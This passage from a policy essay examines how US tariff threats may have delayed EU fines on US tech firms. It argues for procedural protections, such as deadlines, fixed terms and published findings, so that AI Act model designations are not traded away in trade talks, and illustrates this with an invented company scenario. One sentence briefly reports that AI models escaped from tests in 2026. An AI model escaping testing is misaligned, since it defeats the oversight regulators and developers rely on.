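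On 5 September 2025, after the Commission fined Google, President Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act (The Washington Times, 2025). Such an investigation can lead to tariffs if the US finds that another country treats US companies unfairly. DW calls these investigations Trump's new way to impose tariffs after the Supreme Court ruled against his near-global ones.

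US negotiators also made offers. On 24 November, they linked a deal on steel tariffs to "more balanced" digital rules (De La Feld, 2025, *US administration presses EU for big-tech*). The tariffs were still 50% the following April.

On 16 December, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies including DHL and SAP, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Threats like this draw more companies into lobbying. A German logistics company may have no view on platform rules, but it now has a reason to ask Berlin to get them softened. The EU replied that it would keep enforcing its rules "without discrimination", according to LexisNexis' *U.S. threatens retaliation over ‘unreasonable’ EU tech regulations* (2025).

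The dispute got worse in July 2026. On 21 July, a group of 25 US lawmakers asked Trump to act against the EU's digital rules, including by opening trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer answered that real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*). On 24 July, Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation, according to *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026). It is unclear whether the US formally opened it.

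At the end of July, the Commission extended its suspension of countermeasures covering €93 billion of imports from the US (European Commission, 2026). Its powers to enforce the AI Act took effect on 2 August. The same commissioners were therefore trying to calm a trade dispute while preparing to supervise American AI companies.

Most of these threats concerned competition, online content and digital taxes, and AI was a side issue. But Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The code still came out that July. By June 2026, newly proposed EU AI rules were among the unresolved disputes, according to *US-EU trade tensions persist over digital taxes, other issues* (Dress, 2026).

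Some of the strongest lobbying on the AI Act came from within Europe. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The lobbying may well have contributed to the delay, though the technical standards that companies needed were also late. The duties for general-purpose models started on time.

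The Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections in November 2026 could ease the pressure, but not soon. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI agreement. In that report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called working with Congress an opportunity that would take time. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and even then the administration can open a Section 301 investigation without its consent.

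### Three sets of delayed fines

News outlets have reported that the Commission has held back fines on US technology companies three times since early 2025. *EU’s retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers* (Crofts, Hirst and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two cases, and Heise's *Halt of Google fine* describes the third. The information in the table's third column comes mostly from the outlets' unnamed sources.

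| Fine | Dates | What outlets reported | What officials said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million | Expected in early April 2025, issued on 23 April | The Commission pulled the fines as its trade negotiators arrived in Washington | In February, that US pressure would not delay the decisions |
| Google, €2.95 billion | Expected on 1 September 2025, issued on 5 September | Šefčovič opposed the fine and von der Leyen's team shelved it | That the investigation was "still ongoing" and he had not intervened to cancel the fine |
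| Google, €890 million | Expected in March 2026, issued on 23 July | Von der Leyen personally stopped it | In May, that the Commission cared more about compliance than about simply issuing a fine |

The best evidence of political and trade pressure is from September 2025. Insurance Journal's *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (2025) reported that Google had been told on a Friday to expect the fine on Monday, and that three people blamed the delay on Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's questions about it. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reported that senior figures outside the competition team were worried. The Commission's denial, reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*, leaves open the possibility that he delayed the fine without cancelling it. Šefčovič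 said that he supported the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera.

The report about March 2026, from Handelsblatt and Capitol Forum, is less well supported. The campaigners who protested about it conceded in their letter that nobody had confirmed the decision (Check My Ads, 2026). Delays also have ordinary causes, as MLex's *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* argues about another case from the same period.

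The size of a fine is an even weaker sign of pressure. Crofts and colleagues write that an earlier competition commissioner set a low fine for Meta in November 2024 to avoid angering Trump. But in late August 2025, according to Insurance Journal, unnamed people told Reuters that Google faced a "modest" fine. About a week later, the fine came to €2.95 billion.

All the fines arrived in the end, but a similar delay would matter more when designating an AI model. A fine that comes four months late still punishes the company, whereas a designation that slips from March to July may come after the model has been openly released. The delay would also be harder to notice. Google knew a fine was coming and journalists had a date to check, but the AI Act sets no date for a designation, and the provider might not know that officials had drafted one.

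A commissioner would have an understandable reason to agree to wait. Crofts and colleagues report that European carmakers stood to pay an extra $500 million, about €430 million, for August 2025 alone if the US broke its promise to cut car tariffs. In the starting case for the decision rule, designating a model brings an expected net gain of €15 million. If designation raised the chance of losing one month's tariff cut by 3.5 percentage points, the expected cost to carmakers would cancel that gain.

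Kydland and Prescott's objection to case-by-case decisions applies here, even though waiting might be right for a single model. A government that gets one designation postponed by threatening tariffs on cars has good reason to make the same threat about the next model.

### Pressure to act, and the charge of protectionism

Politicians and campaigners also press the Commission to move faster. After the reports about March 2026, the European Parliament called for the Digital Markets Act cases to be concluded immediately and without political considerations, according to Heise. Parliament is right that political considerations should not affect the cases, but its demand for quick decisions and fines is also political pressure.

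Members of the European Parliament made similar demands of the AI Office after AI models escaped from tests that summer. According to Uuk, the November open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain added that full enforcement would benefit European companies. That may be true, but US officials could quote it as evidence of protectionism, so the Commission should keep this argument out of any designation.

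Critics already make this charge against other digital laws. ITIF's *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026) calls the Digital Markets Act an "extractive mechanism". ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Greer made a similar point, saying the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU budget, and contrasted them with a large state-backed loan to Airbus.

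A high share of American models among those designated doesn't show bias when American companies dominate the market. Suppose the Commission examines ten models below the compute threshold, eight of them American, and designates five, four of them American. It has designated half of the American models (four of eight) and half of the others (one of two), though a critic could still say that 80% of the designated models are American. To show that the rates were equal, the Commission needs records of the models it examined but did not designate.

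The charge would be much harder to answer if the Commission did not designate a European company's model that resembled a designated American one. European leaders have reasons to want that. In November 2026, they met Mistral's chief executive and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin to discuss building Europe's AI industry and developing the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). It is sensible to discuss both at one meeting, but such a meeting would be a bad place to discuss whether to designate Mistral's next model.

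### What independence has achieved elsewhere

Many governments protect central banks from this kind of pressure because politicians facing an election may want low interest rates now and accept inflation later. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988, without weaker growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that strong opposition to inflation from a country's financial industry may cause both the central bank's independence and the low inflation.

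There is less research on bank supervisors, but their work is closer to the AI Office's. Quintyn and Taylor, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2002, describe how South Korea's finance ministry directly supervised merchant banks and other nonbanks before the country's 1997 crisis. The ministry's weak oversight encouraged them to take more risk than the commercial banks, which had a separate supervisor. In a study of 43 countries for the Bank of England, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) found that banks had fewer bad loans after reforms that made supervisors more independent. Governments often pass such reforms together with others, so it is hard to tell how much independence contributed.

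These studies mostly measure legal independence, and a government can still pressure a legally independent official informally. An independent supervisor may also come to favour the industry it deals with every day. People can judge a central bank within a few years by whether it has met a fairly clear target, but they can't judge an AI designation authority this way because most of the disasters it tries to prevent would not have happened anyway. This weakens the case for giving the authority as much freedom as a central bank, but not the case for keeping trade officials out of its tests.

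### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it would make harder | Evidence | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | Trade officials holding back a finding | Moderate, from bank supervisors | The Parliament and the Council |
| Long fixed terms | Punishing an expert for an unwelcome finding | Moderate, mostly from central banks | The Commission, for the panel |
| Votes by several members | Leaning on one official | Weak | The Commission |
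| Automatic investigation after an alert | Closing an alert quietly | Indirect, from rules for failing banks | Probably the Commission |
| Deadlines | Waiting for trade talks to end | Mixed | The Commission |
| Published reasons | Trading a designation for something else | Indirect, from the ESRB | The Commission |
| Separate budget | Starving the AI Office of staff | Mixed | The Parliament and the Council |
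| Joint tests with other countries | Calling the result protectionist | None yet | The Commission and its partners |

Giving the decision to an independent agency would protect it most thoroughly, but EU law makes that difficult. Since a judgment in 1958, the EU's courts have limited how much discretion lawmakers may give to an agency that the treaties do not provide for, and weighing seven unranked criteria involves a lot of discretion. An agency that established the facts about a model and left the final decision to the Commission would carry less legal risk.

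Fixed terms work only if someone fills the post when they end. The EU data protection supervisor's mandate expired in December 2024, and by the following summer the EU had still not chosen who would hold the post next, according to Euronews' *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission’s silence on EU privacy chief*. The scientific panel has a more basic weakness, because its members serve only two years and need the Commission to reappoint them. A non-renewable term of five or six years would remove that reason to please the Commission.

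Having several members vote spreads the pressure among them but does not remove it. FSOC's approach has shifted with the administration even though designation needs a two-thirds majority. The Basel Committee has many members, yet it agreed to the banking-union adjustment that EU lawmakers had wanted.

A separate budget can make a supervisor dependent on the companies it oversees. Fees from banks funded the US thrift regulator, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12% to 15% of them in the years before it failed in 2008. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms for their supervision, but the AI Act has no such fee. If lawmakers added one, they should spread it over enough companies that the AI Office could act against any of them without putting its budget at risk.

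The Commission cannot be relied on to publish sensitive material on request. It refused access to a risk report by the social network X on general grounds, without assessing the report. The European Ombudsman (2026) found that this was maladministration, but such findings are not binding (MLex, 2026). The procedure should therefore set out what the Commission must publish and when.

Joint testing is the least proven of these ideas but may be the best answer to the charge of protectionism. If laboratories in Canada and Singapore get the same results as the AI Office, the results are hard to dismiss as European industrial policy. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Canada and Singapore, called in September 2026 for shared incident reports and assessment by qualified external experts. The US, China,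 the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Partners would be taking a risk, because the US trade office's December 2025 threat extended to "other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy" (quoted in MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). They might be safer publishing only their test results and leaving the EU to decide what follows from them.

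### An alert during tariff talks

Suppose Maddrow, an invented Californian company, has sold access to its model Maddrow-5 since January. It trained the model with half the threshold compute and plans to release it openly on 1 June. The scientific panel sends an alert on 1 March, while the EU and the US are negotiating over car tariffs.

| Step | Present procedure | Can it stall unseen? | Protected procedure |
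|---|---|---|---|
| The alert arrives | The AI Office asks the panel for more information, so the two-week period does not start | Yes | The alert counts as complete on 8 March unless the office says in writing what is missing |
| First decision | The office asks Maddrow for documents, or closes the alert without giving reasons | Yes | An investigation opens by 22 March, and the AI Board receives the alert |
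| Testing | No deadline applies, and US officials ask the office to wait for the talks | Yes | Five assessors with fixed terms finish testing by 30 April, and the office records every contact with a government |
| Hearing | Maddrow comments on a draft | Only before the draft is sent | Maddrow comments between 3 and 17 May |
| Other departments | The trade department asks for a better moment | Yes | The assessors vote and publish their finding on 20 May; other departments may comment but cannot change it |
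| Commissioners | The president leaves the draft off the agenda | Yes | The commissioners accept or reject the finding by 27 May and publish their reasons |

Under the present procedure, the talks might overrun from April into June without anyone deciding to spare Maddrow from designation. The AI Office would be waiting for documents, and the trade department would only have asked about timing. After the open release, officials could reasonably say that designation would no longer achieve much. A journalist investigating the delay would find that five people had each caused a short part of it.

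The protected procedure leaves only five days between the commissioners' deadline and the release, and Maddrow could still bring the release forward. The commissioners could also reject a sound finding. But they would have to do so under their own names and despite published test results, and other governments would know what the threat had achieved.

The Commission could do much of this without new legislation. It could set the dates in its own rules, keep the record of contacts and promise to vote on every finding. These commitments would bind it less firmly than a law, and a future Commission could withdraw them, though it would have to do so in public.

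### What elected politicians should decide

Di Sario (2025), in *Blackmail or realpolitik*, reports that some analysts called the Commission's delay of the 2025 Google fine good strategy. Their case deserves a serious answer, because if designating one model leads to the loss of thousands of jobs in car factories, experts on AI testing have no mandate to decide that the loss is justified. Voters can't remove these experts, whereas the European Parliament can at least dismiss the Commission.

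But the experts can say whether Maddrow-5 performs as well as models in the systemic-risk category without making that choice, because the price of cars has no bearing on the answer. The EU already divides a decision this way when a large bank fails, with experts doing the technical work and a politically accountable body answering for the result. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for the bank, and the Commission then has 24 hours to endorse it or object with reasons. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the endorsement gives the plan its legal force, so anyone challenging the plan must sue the Commission.

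The division is less clear for AI than for banks. Deciding which older models to compare Maddrow-5 with, or how much weight to give its users relative to its test scores, is partly political. Politicians should therefore make those choices for all models before they know which company will gain. They should also keep control of the AI Office's budget, the compute threshold and the duties that follow designation. They shouldn't choose the tests for a particular model, edit the results or decide when the assessors publish them.

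The commissioners probably could not lawfully reject a finding because of tariffs. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, which leaves it some freedom, but the criteria in Annex XIII do not include trade. EU courts can also annul a decision if an institution used its power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. In practice, someone other than the provider would have to sue, because the provider benefits from escaping designation.

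The commissioners would therefore be tempted to blame the evidence when their real reason was trade, so the assessors should publish their finding before the commissioners meet. If the commissioners still want to wait until a negotiation ends, they should say so and set a date, perhaps three months away, on which they must vote again.
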